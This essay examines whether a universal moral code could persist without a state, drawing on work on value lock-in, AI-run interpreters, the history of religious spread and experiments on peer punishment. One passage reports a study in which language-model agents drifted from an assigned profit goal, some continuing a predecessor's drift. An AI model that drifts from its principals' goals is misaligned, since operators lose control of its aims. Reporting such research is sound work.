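Some customs hold across long distances. Governments respected the immunity of ambassadors for centuries before a treaty codified it in 1961. Each government had its own envoys abroad to protect, and it is difficult to arrest an ambassador without other governments noticing. Custom may therefore be enough to uphold a simple rule whose breaches are easy to see. A ban on dangerous research would be much harder to uphold this way, because people would have to agree on which research was dangerous, often without being able to see it.

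### What has brought down states

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four past sources of instability in the governments of sovereign states: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. The list needs some adjustment for a code that has no state.

Foreign intervention would matter only while the code was still spreading, because there would be no outsiders once everyone shared it. Until then, followers might also lose faith in the code if outsiders seemed to live better. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Independent space colonies could make such comparisons possible again later.

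Caplan considers succession crises by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A code without a leader can't have a succession crisis, but its followers still die, and how much the code changes depends on how faithfully each generation teaches its norms to the next.

New technology threatens a code at least as much as a state. Agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such effects to end once people have invented all the major technologies, or earlier if one coalition becomes too dominant for any invention to threaten it. A code without a ruler has no such coalition in command, so it would have to survive every major invention. Each new technology would also raise questions that the code's founders never considered. Finnveden and colleagues observe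 that the Bible's writers didn't record their views in enough detail to show what they would have thought about new moral dilemmas.

A moral code collapses if enough people stop following it, so its opponents don't need to seize power or win over an army. In the earlier model, far fewer people had to abandon a demanding code than an undemanding one before it collapsed. A government facing a revolt can send soldiers who are still loyal, but a code has only its remaining followers to defend it, and they would all be deciding at the same time whether it was still worth following.

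## The case that technology could hold a code in place

Followers who couldn't change their minds would not face this decision. MacAskill argues, in an essay for Forethought on persistent path-dependence, that people may one day be able to make their own beliefs permanent, and that this is one of several ways technology could keep values from changing.

He accepts that civilization has always been in flux, but he doesn't think this shows that it always will be. A roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He argues that people have failed to control the future because they die, can't precisely determine the next generation's values, and can't set up institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes once they are gone. He thinks it reasonably likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task at least as well as a human, will arrive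 within our lifetimes and speed up invention so much that these limits disappear within years or decades.

### Immortal followers and designed heirs

MacAskill illustrates immortality with Stalin, who could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself if he had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s. Immortality would matter to a code without a ruler because its followers could also live on, so they wouldn't have to pass it to anyone.

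Longer lives might make less difference than this suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that software is also immortal, yet it rots. If each immortal follower had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of abandoning the code for good, half would have left after about 700 years.

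People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AIs whose preferences their makers can choose, and thinks parents will probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator with this power would hardly need surveillance, because the population would sincerely support him. But MacAskill says the same technology could entrench values without any dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought science usually advances because older scientists die and people with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop when each generation starts designing the next to agree with it.

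Technology could hold a moral code in place without anyone planning it. Parents and companies would only have to choose the respectable values of their time, as most of them probably would. This would fix a single worldwide code only if nearly everyone already agreed on what was respectable.

### Beliefs that nobody can shake

MacAskill's third technology is strong self-modification, the ability to choose exactly what to believe and want. A religious zealot might make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence could ever change his mind. Someone could also choose preferences that would leave him no reason to undo the choice, such as wanting to obey a religious teacher and to go on wanting to obey.

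MacAskill thinks this might spread well beyond zealots. People could face strong social pressure to make themselves permanently abhor views that their community regards as racist or communist, for example. The pressure might build because, once a few people have made themselves incapable of holding a hateful opinion, those who decline to do the same will seem to want to remain able to hold it. If others could also verify the change, outsiders could no longer pretend to share the code. MacAskill presents this as a possibility and has no evidence that people would go so far.

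His examples also show a limit, because people who agree that racism is abhorrent often disagree about what is racist. If they all made their abhorrence permanent, they might make that disagreement permanent too.

### Preserving the words and their meaning

Preserving the words is the easier problem. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on digital error correction, which in its simplest form means keeping several copies and going with the majority. Suppose there are three copies of a code, and each has a 0.01 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies go bad, and the probability of that is

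3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 per cent. If people repair the copies every year, the chance of losing the text within a thousand years is still about one in four. With nine copies, the chance of losing it within a million years is only about 1.2 per cent.

Copies stored on one computer may not fail independently, because a meteor that hits the computer would damage them all at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore recommend storing copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

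One proposal for preserving a code's meaning is to store minds that understand it. An emulation of a founder's brain could answer questions about the founder's views at any level of detail. If nobody can make one, an AI could question the founders at length about how they would apply the code in borderline cases. The founders who wrote the land rule could tell it whether sighting land counts as arriving, and whether being shipwrecked there or sending a robot ahead of the crew does. If two expeditions quarrelled centuries later, people could start a fresh copy of the emulation or AI, explain the facts and ask who has to leave. Copies on every coast could settle the disputes that Hobbes thought required a judge appointed by a sovereign.

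Finnveden and colleagues have doubts about this part. Error correction can ensure that a program runs correctly, but the program may still arrive at different values. An AI judge has to learn about a changed world, and learning could shift its values if they are mixed in with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in humans. The concepts people use to state a rule may change too. For example, it isn't obvious what "arrives first" means for colonists who travel as data.

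Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions against drift. An institution could start every case with a fresh copy of its AI system, or give many copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their verdicts. A copy that had learned less could question one that had learned more. If some argument still caused trouble, the institution could keep its systems away from it, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technological progress. They think an institution could probably eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to, but admit they have no argument that rules out every source of it.

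An experiment with AI agents suggests that fresh copies may not be enough. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market, then sent them messages urging them to favour low emissions instead. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, the models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Some continued its drift, and others seemed to recognize the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. These were short simulations with models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how a judge built for permanence would behave. But any judge has to read something about the case before it, and if earlier judges have drifted, their records may pass the drift on.

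Nobody can store a person's judgement yet, but some language models are trained only on old texts. One of the largest, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Telling a modern model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested period models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and found that they mostly kept to their cut-off dates, although some later knowledge may have leaked in.

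An interpreter must represent its founders' time accurately as well as keep out later knowledge. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language settings from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best at assigning high probability to the right answers, but commercial models were much better at writing answers, which is what a judge has to do. No model was fully persuasive, though the researchers saw progress. Founders who trained an interpreter while they were alive to correct it should have an easier task than researchers who reconstruct the dead from their books.

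### Lock-in escape velocity

The technology does not have to work perfectly at first. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can initially secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure it for another twenty, and those twenty to secure it for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the regime's first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in every period, it has a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods, or about ten million years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, the chance that the regime never falls is about 81 per cent. Its survival therefore depends mostly on whether it can keep extending its security faster than new dangers appear, and nobody knows whether a regime could do that.

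MacAskill adds that the world could begin by committing only to some minimal moral norms, which might then lead inexorably to a much more thorough lock-in. He doesn't say how. A ban on a terrible weapon might lead to inspections, then to limits on private research, and then to rules about what people may teach. Each step might seem a modest way to protect the one before it. The process could equally stop at inspections, as arms control often has.

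### Stability that nobody set out to create

*AGI and Lock-in* also raises the possibility that values could stabilize without much effort. This might happen if people had invented everything important, no longer died, and could easily give AI any goal without affecting how capable it was. No set of values would then have much of an advantage over the others.

Personal AI assistants could slow change much sooner. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero model a population in which everyone has an assistant that learns its user's values and also influences them. Because the assistant learns from the past, it pulls its user back towards old values while changing circumstances pull the user towards new ones. If circumstances change steadily, a user's values trail behind by

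(α + λ) / (λ*w*)

steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is the pull of circumstances. With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the delay is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. If α rises to 0.5, it is 120.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a risk of value lock-in, but under steady change it is a delay. The values still change as fast as circumstances do, only later. Even an assistant that never updated its picture would slow the change to a third of its former pace at the default settings, without stopping it. Each assistant also anchors its user to that user's own past, so it would help to preserve a shared code only if people already shared one. (This is a mathematical model, with no data about actual users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar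 loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them and then learn from the result.)

Designers could also build AI to follow changes in a moral code instead of holding it in place. *Alignment is social* (Gillian Hadfield, 2025) argues that static documents such as constitutions aren't enough and that AI should adapt as a society's norms change. An assistant built on that principle would follow those norms however far they drifted.

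### Whether anyone wants it

Hanson agrees that something firmer than habit could hold a code in place. In *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?* (2025), he observes that religions with sacred texts resisted changes to dogma better than religions did before writing. By his account, English changed much more between *The Tempest* in 1611 and *Frankenstein* in 1818 than it has since, because scholars wrote grammars and dictionaries. Engineering standards similarly kept the sizes of parts stable, and software libraries did the same for many programming habits.

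Hanson's comparison of the two periods of English is an impression rather than a measurement, and wider schooling may explain part of it. But English is a useful example because it has no official academy. Speakers correct one another and can point to a dictionary. Hanson thinks AI and surveillance could let people define and verify norms in the same way, down to what emotions someone expressed, and so hold those norms in place far more firmly than any ancient scripture did. Such a system might rot, as he thinks law and regulation are doing, but he notes that English and most of mathematics don't seem to, and concludes that simple systems might last.

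Hanson thinks the main obstacle today is that people don't want this. Over the last few centuries, he writes, they have rejected religious texts and freely reinterpreted constitutions and laws. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he also hopes for a different use of AI, in which capitalist competition shapes the cultures of AIs and so ends drift. He worries that people will instead pass laws tying AI to human culture, which are the very laws that someone trying to preserve a human code would want.

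This obstacle might prevent lock-in, but it wouldn't end lock-in that had already begun, because followers of a code that included its own permanence among its values would want to preserve it.

### Who would build and maintain it

Bostrom's self-enforcing code had no ruler, but the people who build and maintain such systems may become one. MacAskill's account of AI-run institutions begins with a global hegemon that builds an AGI to enforce a constitution, gives it the power to do so, and periodically reloads the original AGI to check its successors. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise argues that an institution could resist all opponents if it already had uncontested military and economic power. It also favours central interpretation of complex goals, because parts of an institution that each kept their own version of its values might diverge and come into conflict.

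MacAskill describes an alternative in which two countries sign a treaty and build machines that enforce it and that both countries can inspect. In principle, every country could join. But if the machines could overpower anyone who broke the treaty, they would be in command of the world, so this wouldn't be a ruler-free singleton either.

An interpreter without any power would come closer to the original idea. A dictionary can't punish anyone, but people use it to settle arguments because they expect one another to go by it. Thousands of communities could keep copies of a stored interpreter, and traders could shun anyone who ignored its answers.

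The interpreter would need people to maintain it, just as a dictionary needs editors. Somebody would have to choose how to describe each case to it, move it to new hardware and repair its faults. A maintainer who sent the same update to every copy could change the code everywhere at once, and a majority vote among the copies wouldn't reveal the change, since they would all agree. Communities could protect themselves by refusing updates they distrusted, but then the copies might come to differ, and people would again have several codes with the same wording.

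### Where the three views part

The three views give different answers to these questions:

1. Can a universal creed spread through the advantages of membership alone, or does it need a state behind it?
2. Will ordinary people punish breaches when doing so costs them something and nobody organizes them?
3. How have communities without a state kept their codes in force, and could their methods work among billions of strangers?
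4. Why do people who share a doctrine split over what it means?
5. How accurately does one generation pass its norms to the next, and do the errors cancel out or accumulate?
6. Why do beliefs that once dominated a society lose their hold?
7. Would people accept an AI's reading of their code when it went against their own?
8. Could AI persuasion and teaching keep each new generation to the same code?
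9. Could drugs, genetic changes or brain devices fix a person's values?

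## Whether universal creeds have spread without state power

No creed has ever reached all of humanity. In 2020, Christians made up 28.8 per cent of the world's population, Muslims 25.6, Hindus 14.9, Buddhists 4.1 and Jews 0.2, according to the Pew Research Center report *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025). Another 24.2 per cent had no religion. The report classifies people by the religion they say they have and counts all Christian denominations together, so the number of people who share any one code must be smaller.

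In at least 192 of the 201 countries and territories in the report, a single group is the majority. Christians are the majority in 120 and Muslims in 53. Creeds have often come to dominate a country but never the world, so it is reasonable to suspect that governments strongly influence how far a creed spreads. But a government could help a creed get started, grow from a minority to nearly everyone, or remain dominant, and the evidence is different for each.

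### Getting started

Christianity before the emperor Constantine is the best-known case of a creed that grew without a state. In *Conversion and Christian Growth*, the first chapter of *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark asked how fast it must have grown. He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number rose by 40 per cent a decade. After 26 decades, that gives

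1,000 × 1.4²⁶ ≈ 6.3 million

Christians would have made up about a tenth of the Roman Empire by the year 300 if their numbers grew by 40 per cent a decade. That is only about 3.4 per cent a year, so a congregation of a hundred had to gain three or four people annually, including births. The historian Bart Ehrman points out in *Playing with the Numbers of Christians* that the Mormon Church has grown at almost exactly the same rate since the nineteenth century.

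In *Christian Number and its Implications* (1998), the historian Keith Hopkins worked out what steady growth in the number of Christians would have meant at different dates in a Roman Empire of roughly 60 million people.

| Year | Christians | Share of the empire |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,400 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 210,000 | 0.35% |
| 250 | 1.1 million | 1.8% |
| 300 | 6 million | 10% |
| 350 | 32 million | 53% |

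These numbers are all estimates. The Acts of the Apostles claims 5,000 believers within a short time of the Crucifixion, but Jerusalem probably had no more than 20,000 inhabitants, and Stark thinks ancient writers used such figures for effect. He chose 1,000 as a conservative starting number. Ehrman finds even that too high. He calculates that if about 20 people believed in the resurrection at the start, Christianity had to grow by 56 per cent a decade to reach six million by 312. Starting with one-fiftieth as many believers therefore changes the required growth rate surprisingly little, and neither estimate requires mass conversions.

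The six million is also a guess, and it may be too high. Patheos' *The First Christians and the Urban Thesis* discusses an argument that six million Christians could not have fitted into the empire's cities, where most historians place them, if only a tenth of the population was urban. The reply is that the cities held nearly a fifth of the population. Even then, six million Christians would have been about half of all city dwellers, so either the religion had already reached many villages or there were fewer Christians than that.

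Historians also doubt the smooth curve. Hopkins himself compared it to goalposts, arbitrarily placed but useful to measure the game against. Real membership probably rose and fell, and church leaders may have counted people who still sacrificed to the old gods. Ehrman writes in *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow* that specialists received Stark's book badly because he used ancient sources uncritically. Ehrman nevertheless considers the growth calculations by far the book's most significant part.

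Hopkins argues that Christianity grew fastest in absolute terms during the third century, when emperors first persecuted it systematically, and that persecution helped it grow. The growth curve isn't evidence that persecution helped, because anything that grows at a constant rate makes its largest absolute gains last. Hopkins suggests that fear of persecution pulled Christians together and put off insincere hangers-on, which would make faking less attractive in the earlier model of a self-enforcing code. The early churches also seem to have been much like the model's small sect, which dealt mostly with its own members but stayed open to newcomers.

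Whichever starting figure is right, Christians went from a handful to perhaps several million under governments that either ignored or punished them. Other creeds also began without state support. Buddhists had been preaching in northern India for a century or more before the emperor Ashoka backed them. The religion founded by Mani, a prophet born in Mesopotamia in 216, had followers in Roman North Africa in the fourth century and in China by the seventh. Marxism had millions of supporters in Europe before any Marxist party governed a country. Islam is the main exception, since Muhammad governed Medina from 622, about twelve years after he began to preach. Most new sects stay small with or without official help, but these cases show that a creed can begin to spread without a state behind it.

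### From a minority to nearly everyone

Constantine took up Christianity in 312, and the Edict of Milan ended official persecution the next year. He paid for churches and excused the clergy from expensive civic duties. Theodosius I went much further, ordering his subjects in 380 to follow the version of Christianity agreed at the Council of Nicaea and banning sacrifice to the old gods in 391 and 392. The destruction of the Serapeum, a great pagan temple in Alexandria, also dates from 391, according to the Publishers Weekly review of Peter Heather's *Christendom*.

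Christians might have become a majority without any of this. Stark's curve can't continue forever, because by about 367 it would have more Christians than the empire had people. A more realistic version assumes that people convert when they meet converts, so growth slows as the unconverted run out. Peter Turchin, in *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, fitted a curve of this kind to Roger Bagnall's estimates for Egypt, which rest on the number of people with Christian names in surviving papyri. His curve was very close to Stark's, although Stark had not seen Bagnall's data when he chose his growth rate. Turchin then added a list of pagan and Christian high officials from 324 to 455, and these data also fell near the curve.

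If the ratio of Christians to everyone else rose by 40 per cent every decade from AD 40, Christians would have reached half the population in about 367 and nine-tenths in about 432. They would have been about 60 per cent when Theodosius came to power in 379. On these numbers, Christianity seems to have needed almost no help from the emperors to spread.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The later points on Turchin's graph represent office-holders, and men who wanted high office after 324 had to please emperors who, except for Julian, were Christians. Those points may therefore measure state patronage. A smooth curve also doesn't show that the same cause operated throughout. Christianity might have spread by word of mouth to 10 or 20 per cent and then stalled if the emperors had not taken over.

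Christians east of the Roman frontier offer a rough comparison, because no Persian king ever converted. They had large communities in Iraq, and their missionaries reached the Chinese capital in 635, but they never became the majority in China or in Persia as a whole. A ruler who adopts a creed can help it spread within his borders but make it suspect in enemy states. Constantine's conversion probably made things worse for Christians in Persia, which was Rome's enemy. Shapur II began a long persecution of them around 340, partly because he suspected them of sympathy with Rome.

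One empire and one neighbour provide little evidence. In *Christianity spread faster in small, politically structured societies*, Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2018) examined how long 70 Austronesian cultures took to convert. These cultures speak languages with a common ancestor, and their territories stretch from Madagascar across Southeast Asia to the Pacific. A culture counted as converted once half its people were Christian, and the conversions took place between 1668 and 1950, according to *The spread of Christianity in Austronesian societies* (2019), an economist's summary. The cultures' populations ranged from 62 to 500,000, and their political organisation ranged from no central authority to several levels of it.

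Neighbouring or related societies may convert at similar speeds because they copy each other or inherited similar customs. Watts and colleagues therefore adjusted for common ancestry, using a family tree of the societies' languages, and for contact, using a measure of distance. They also accounted for how isolated each culture had been and when missionaries arrived.

Conversion to Christianity in the Pacific typically took less than 30 years. Population size was the strongest predictor of how long it took, and larger populations took longer. Societies with political leadership converted faster. Social inequality had no reliable effect, which counts against the idea that people converted because Christianity promised equality to those at the bottom. Church Times' *Christianity in Pacific analysed* (2018) reports that missionaries commonly focused on leaders and offered them goods and access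 to trade.

Societies varied widely in how long they took to convert. The people of Kapingamarangi, a small atoll in Micronesia, all converted within a year after a famine. The Kwaio of the Solomon Islands killed several missionaries, and it took about 65 years for half of them to convert. About a third still keep their earlier beliefs. The slowest society in the sample took 205 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *How Do Religious Ideologies Spread?* (2018).

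Societies without chiefs did convert, so leaders sped up the process but weren't essential. This is only a correlation, though, and half a population is far short of nearly everyone. Foreign traders or colonial governments also backed many of the missionaries, so even a society without its own rulers wasn't necessarily free of state power. The size effect is discouraging for a worldwide code, since the largest culture in the sample had half a million people and the world has about 16,000 times as many.

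Islam under the caliphates shows that a government can rule people for a long time without converting them. Arab armies had conquered most of Iran by 651. In *Conversion to Islam in the medieval period* (1979), Richard Bulliet dated the conversions that followed by using biographical dictionaries of Muslim scholars, which often list a man's ancestors. According to *Contours of Conversion*, he assumed that the first distinctively Islamic name in a family belonged to a convert or a convert's child, and estimated the date from the usual length of a generation. The Encyclopaedia Iranica summarizes his finding that conversion in Iran was gradual and limited until 750 and increased rapidly after the Abbasid revolution, which brought a new dynasty of caliphs to power.

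For about a century, most Iranians lived under Muslim rule and paid the tax on non-Muslims without converting to Islam. The Abbasids gave non-Arab converts a much larger place in government, which may help explain why many more people then converted. This rise in conversions would also fit Bostrom's mechanism, except that the state provided the advantages of membership.

Bulliet's curves show only when converts converted, because a family that never converted couldn't produce a Muslim scholar and so can't appear in the dictionaries. The share of the whole population that was Muslim at any date has to come from other evidence. *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity* complains that historians have largely treated Bulliet's book as definitive on Iraq, though he offered it as a tentative essay. *The spread of Islam in the Ottoman Balkans* reports that some trust the method only for Iran, but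 it found a similar curve in a different place and period.

The historian Richard Eaton found that conversion to Islam in South Asia didn't simply follow political power. The largest conversions took place on the fringes of Muslim rule, in eastern Bengal and western Punjab, rather than in its heartland, the upper Gangetic Plain. This is good evidence that rulers can't convert a population just by ruling it. Officials may still have played a part, since in Bengal the Mughal government granted land to settlers who cleared the forest and built mosques.

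Islam spread through Southeast Asia with the help of local kings, though the region can look like the best example of a creed that spread without a state. Muslim merchants brought the religion there and no caliph ever conquered the region, yet Indonesia alone now has more than 200 million Muslims. In one port after another, the local ruler converted early. The rulers of Samudra-Pasai, on Sumatra, were Muslims by the end of the thirteenth century, and those of Melaka, the region's richest port, were Muslims in the fifteenth. The ruler of Gowa, on Sulawesi, converted in 1605, and within a few years he had fought his neighbours until they accepted Islam.

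Communism depended on state power even more. The Bolsheviks had perhaps 24,000 members at the start of 1917, and the Soviet party had about 19 million in the 1980s. The Chinese party began with about fifty members in 1921. It had 1.2 million by 1945, before it controlled the country, but it already governed large areas and had its own army. It now has about 100 million. By around 1980, roughly a third of humanity lived under communist governments. Where communists had to compete for votes, they could win a large following, as in Italy, where they took 34 per cent in 1976, but they won a majority almost nowhere. The membership figures are also weak evidence of belief, because a party card helped people's careers.

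The same doubt applies to every conversion that a state encouraged. Pope Gregory the Great pressed peasants to convert to Christianity by threatening to raise their rents, according to The Spectator's *The rocky path to Christian dominance in Europe*. The peasants complied, but nobody can say how many internalized Christian teachings, though their grandchildren, who grew up with no other religion, very likely did.

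In large societies, the evidence that a universal creed needs state power is strongest at this stage. It is hard to name a large society in which such a creed grew from a small minority to nearly everyone without help from emperors, sultans, local kings or other rulers. That doesn't prove it can't happen, because rulers tend to adopt creeds that are already doing well, and some of these might have spread most of the way without them. Still, there is little historical reason to expect a code without a ruler to spread worldwide through persuasion and the advantages of membership alone.

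### Staying there

Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC, came closer than most ancient rulers to promoting a moral code for everybody. After a bloody war of conquest he became a Buddhist, and he had his instructions carved on rocks and pillars across the empire. He asked his subjects to respect their parents, be generous, spare animals and tolerate one another's sects, and he appointed special officers to make sure they did. The inscriptions contain little Buddhist doctrine. His dynasty fell about fifty years after his death, and there is little sign that the programme outlived him.

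Buddhism outlived Ashoka. Kings in Sri Lanka and later in mainland Southeast Asia supported it, and it is still the majority religion in several of those countries. In India, other patrons supported it for more than a thousand years. The last important ones were the Pala kings of Bengal and Bihar. By then many rulers favoured Hindu temples, and around 1200 Turkish armies sacked the great monasteries. Buddhism nearly disappeared from India. Historians disagree about how much the loss of patronage contributed to this. Lay Buddhists shared many rites with their Hindu neighbours, so once the monks had gone, little may have distinguished the two groups.

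Manichaeism, the religion Mani founded, had less support from rulers. One Persian king let Mani preach, but a later one imprisoned him, and he died in captivity in the 270s. Pagan and later Christian Roman emperors punished his followers. Its one great success with a state came in the 760s, when the ruler of the Uyghurs, a nomadic people with an empire in what is now Mongolia, made it the official religion. That empire fell in 840, the Chinese government suppressed Manichaeism in 843, and the Uyghur kingdoms that followed eventually turned to Buddhism. Small communities survived in south-eastern China for centuries more before dying out.

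Manichaeism faced several hostile states, which is worse than having no state support, and it was also awkward to practise. Its elite could not marry, farm or prepare their own food, and depended on lay followers to feed them. Its disappearance is therefore weak evidence that a creed needs a state to survive.

Jews kept their code for nearly nineteen centuries with hardly any state of their own, often under governments that mistreated them. So a code can persist without state patronage, at least in fairly close communities that live among other people. The Jewish case can't show whether a code could keep its hold on a whole society that way, since there are only 14.8 million Jews in the world by Hackett and colleagues' count.

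The United States is a better test of that. Its constitution has forbidden a national church since 1791, and the last state to support a church stopped in 1833, yet 78.3 per cent of the population was still Christian in 2010. Governments had helped Christianity reach that position, since most of the early settlers came from countries with official churches and several colonies had their own. But once nearly everyone was Christian, the religion stayed dominant for well over a century without an established church, though the government was friendly to it and no rival faith in the country had state support. By 2020 the share had fallen to 64.0 per cent, mainly because people raised as Christians had stopped calling themselves Christian without any government forcing them to.

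## Whether people can enforce a code on one another

For generations after the last American state ended its official church, people who missed Sunday services had to answer to family and neighbours rather than to a magistrate. A code without a ruler would depend on this kind of peer enforcement for all its rules, including those about land and weapons.

People can lose money by enforcing a code on one another. Under the land rule, nobody trades with a party that takes more than its fixed area, so a trader who turns such a party away loses a sale. Suppose there are a hundred traders, and the party will give the land back if ninety of them refuse to deal with it. If ninety-five refuse, any one of them could sell to the party, keep the profit and still live on a coast without land grabs, because the other ninety-four are enough. But if six of them reason this way, only eighty-nine still refuse,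 and the party keeps the land.

This is the second-order free-rider problem. An ordinary free rider breaks a rule that others keep, while a second-order free rider keeps the rule but leaves the punishing to others, and so does better than the people who punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, observe that social scientists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that a state does the punishing, that punishers lose nothing by punishing, or that people also punish those who fail to punish. A code without a ruler can't rely on the first assumption, and the second fails if punishers lose even a little.

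### Punishing those who don't punish

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson explored the third escape in 1992. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two models from that work. In one, a free rider who has been punished starts to cooperate, and the punisher may gain at least as much from this as they lose by punishing. The population then settles into a mixture, because punishers do well while they are rare, cooperators who don't punish do well once punishers are common, and free riders do well once many people won't punish them.

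In the other model, punishers also punish cooperators who fail to punish. This can make cooperation stable, but it can also make any other behavior stable.

A village of a hundred households could keep up a rule that each must burn ten sacks of grain a year, even if nobody benefited from the burning, because any household that stopped on its own would lose more than it saved. Every other household would destroy one sack belonging to any household that refused to burn its grain or to join in the punishment. Joining in would use up half a sack. A household that refused to burn its grain would save ten sacks but lose 99, and one that burned its grain but didn't punish others would save half a sack and also lose 99.

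The arithmetic would be the same if the rule banned secret weapons. Peer enforcement can therefore sustain a universal code without making the code any more likely to be good.

Henrich and Boyd doubt that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. They think a little conformity could sustain punishment instead. In their model, people copy the most successful behavior but also, with a weight α between 0 and 1, the most common one. Without punishment, α would have to exceed one half to keep people cooperating, and a culture that conformist could never adopt anything new.

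Conformity can keep punishment going much more easily, because punishers have little to do where nearly everyone obeys. Suppose people who mean to cooperate or punish fail to do so with probability *e*, and that punishing costs the punisher *k* and the offender *h*. If cooperation and punishment are both common already, punishment stays common as long as

α > *ek* / (*h*(1 − *e*) + 2*ek*).

With *e* = 0.05, *k* = 1 and *h* = 3, α need only be about 0.017. Any conformity, however weak, is enough if there are sufficiently many levels of punishment, because people have to punish a non-punisher only when one person has broken the rule and another has failed to punish them.

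But conformity preserves whatever is already common, good or bad. Henrich and Boyd use competition between groups to explain why cooperative norms spread. If the whole world shared one code, no rival group would have a different one, so this competition couldn't remove a bad code.

Krasnow and colleagues think cooperation and punishment can evolve without competition between groups. In their simulations, people belong to several overlapping groups and punish only some of the offences they see, and those they punish cooperate with them afterwards. Both behaviours then evolve because they benefit the individuals who practise them. However, the largest groups had 25 members, and punishment makes a free rider cooperate only when someone who has punished him is present. Such a person might behave well at home and grab land on any coast where nobody had punished him. The model also leaves out the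 punishment of cooperators, so it can't test whether people would enforce a harmful rule.

Real people may not be willing to enforce every code. The experiments in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) varied whether most of a participant's partners cooperated or defected. Participants punished a defector in a mostly cooperative group much more readily than a cooperator in a group that mostly defected. This gives a code that helps people cooperate some advantage over one that requires them to burn grain. But most harmful codes come with a justification, and people who believe that burning grain brings rain will regard a household that keeps its grain as a free rider.

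### What people do in the laboratory

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders heavily even when they gain nothing material from it, and punish them more the further they fall below the group's standard. In their best-known experiment, from 2002, they put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money to keep or invest in a common project. Each unit invested paid 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 units in total but the investor got back only 0.4. Each student ended up with 32 units if everyone invested everything, and 20 if nobody invested.

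The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice, which meant a punisher couldn't benefit if the target behaved better later. In half the rounds, students could pay one unit to make another member lose three, and about 84 per cent of students did so at least once. In the last round with punishment, 39 per cent invested everything they had, while 59 per cent invested nothing in the last round without it.

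Punishment also destroys money, and Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) note in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* that its costs often exceed what the group gains from better behaviour. The gains may exceed the costs if people stay together for long enough. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes an experiment by Gächter in which the option to punish raised average contributions by 3.6 tokens out of 20 in a ten-round game and by 9.6 tokens in a fifty-round game. Players in the longer game also earned more when they could punish, because the threat alone eventually kept most of them contributing.

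These results don't hold everywhere. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on a similar ten-round game played by 1,120 people in 16 cities. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In some cities, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, participants often punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had. Some of this was probably revenge, since punished free riders may guess that a generous member punished them.

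People punished cooperators more often in cities where surveys found greater tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. A comparison of only 16 cities is weak evidence about causes. Still, peer punishment worked best where courts and police also worked well, which counts somewhat against the idea that a shared code could work without a ruler.

People in different countries also disagree about what a decent punishment is. In 2021 Kimmo Eriksson and co-authors published a survey of 22,863 people in 57 countries about how appropriate it is to respond to various breaches with gossip, shunning or confrontation, among other things. In every country, people who thought worse of a breach approved more of a sanction. But in countries where people disapproved more of shunning and physical confrontation, they tended to approve more of gossip. The survey used convenience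 samples, and opinions about punishment may not match what people do. If the differences are real, two peoples could agree about a crime and each be appalled by how the other punishes it. A worldwide code would also need rules about punishment.

*Informal punishment of non-cooperators* (Eriksson, 2017), a dissertation, questions the common assumption that people earn a good reputation by punishing others. If they don't, people have one less reason to volunteer to punish.

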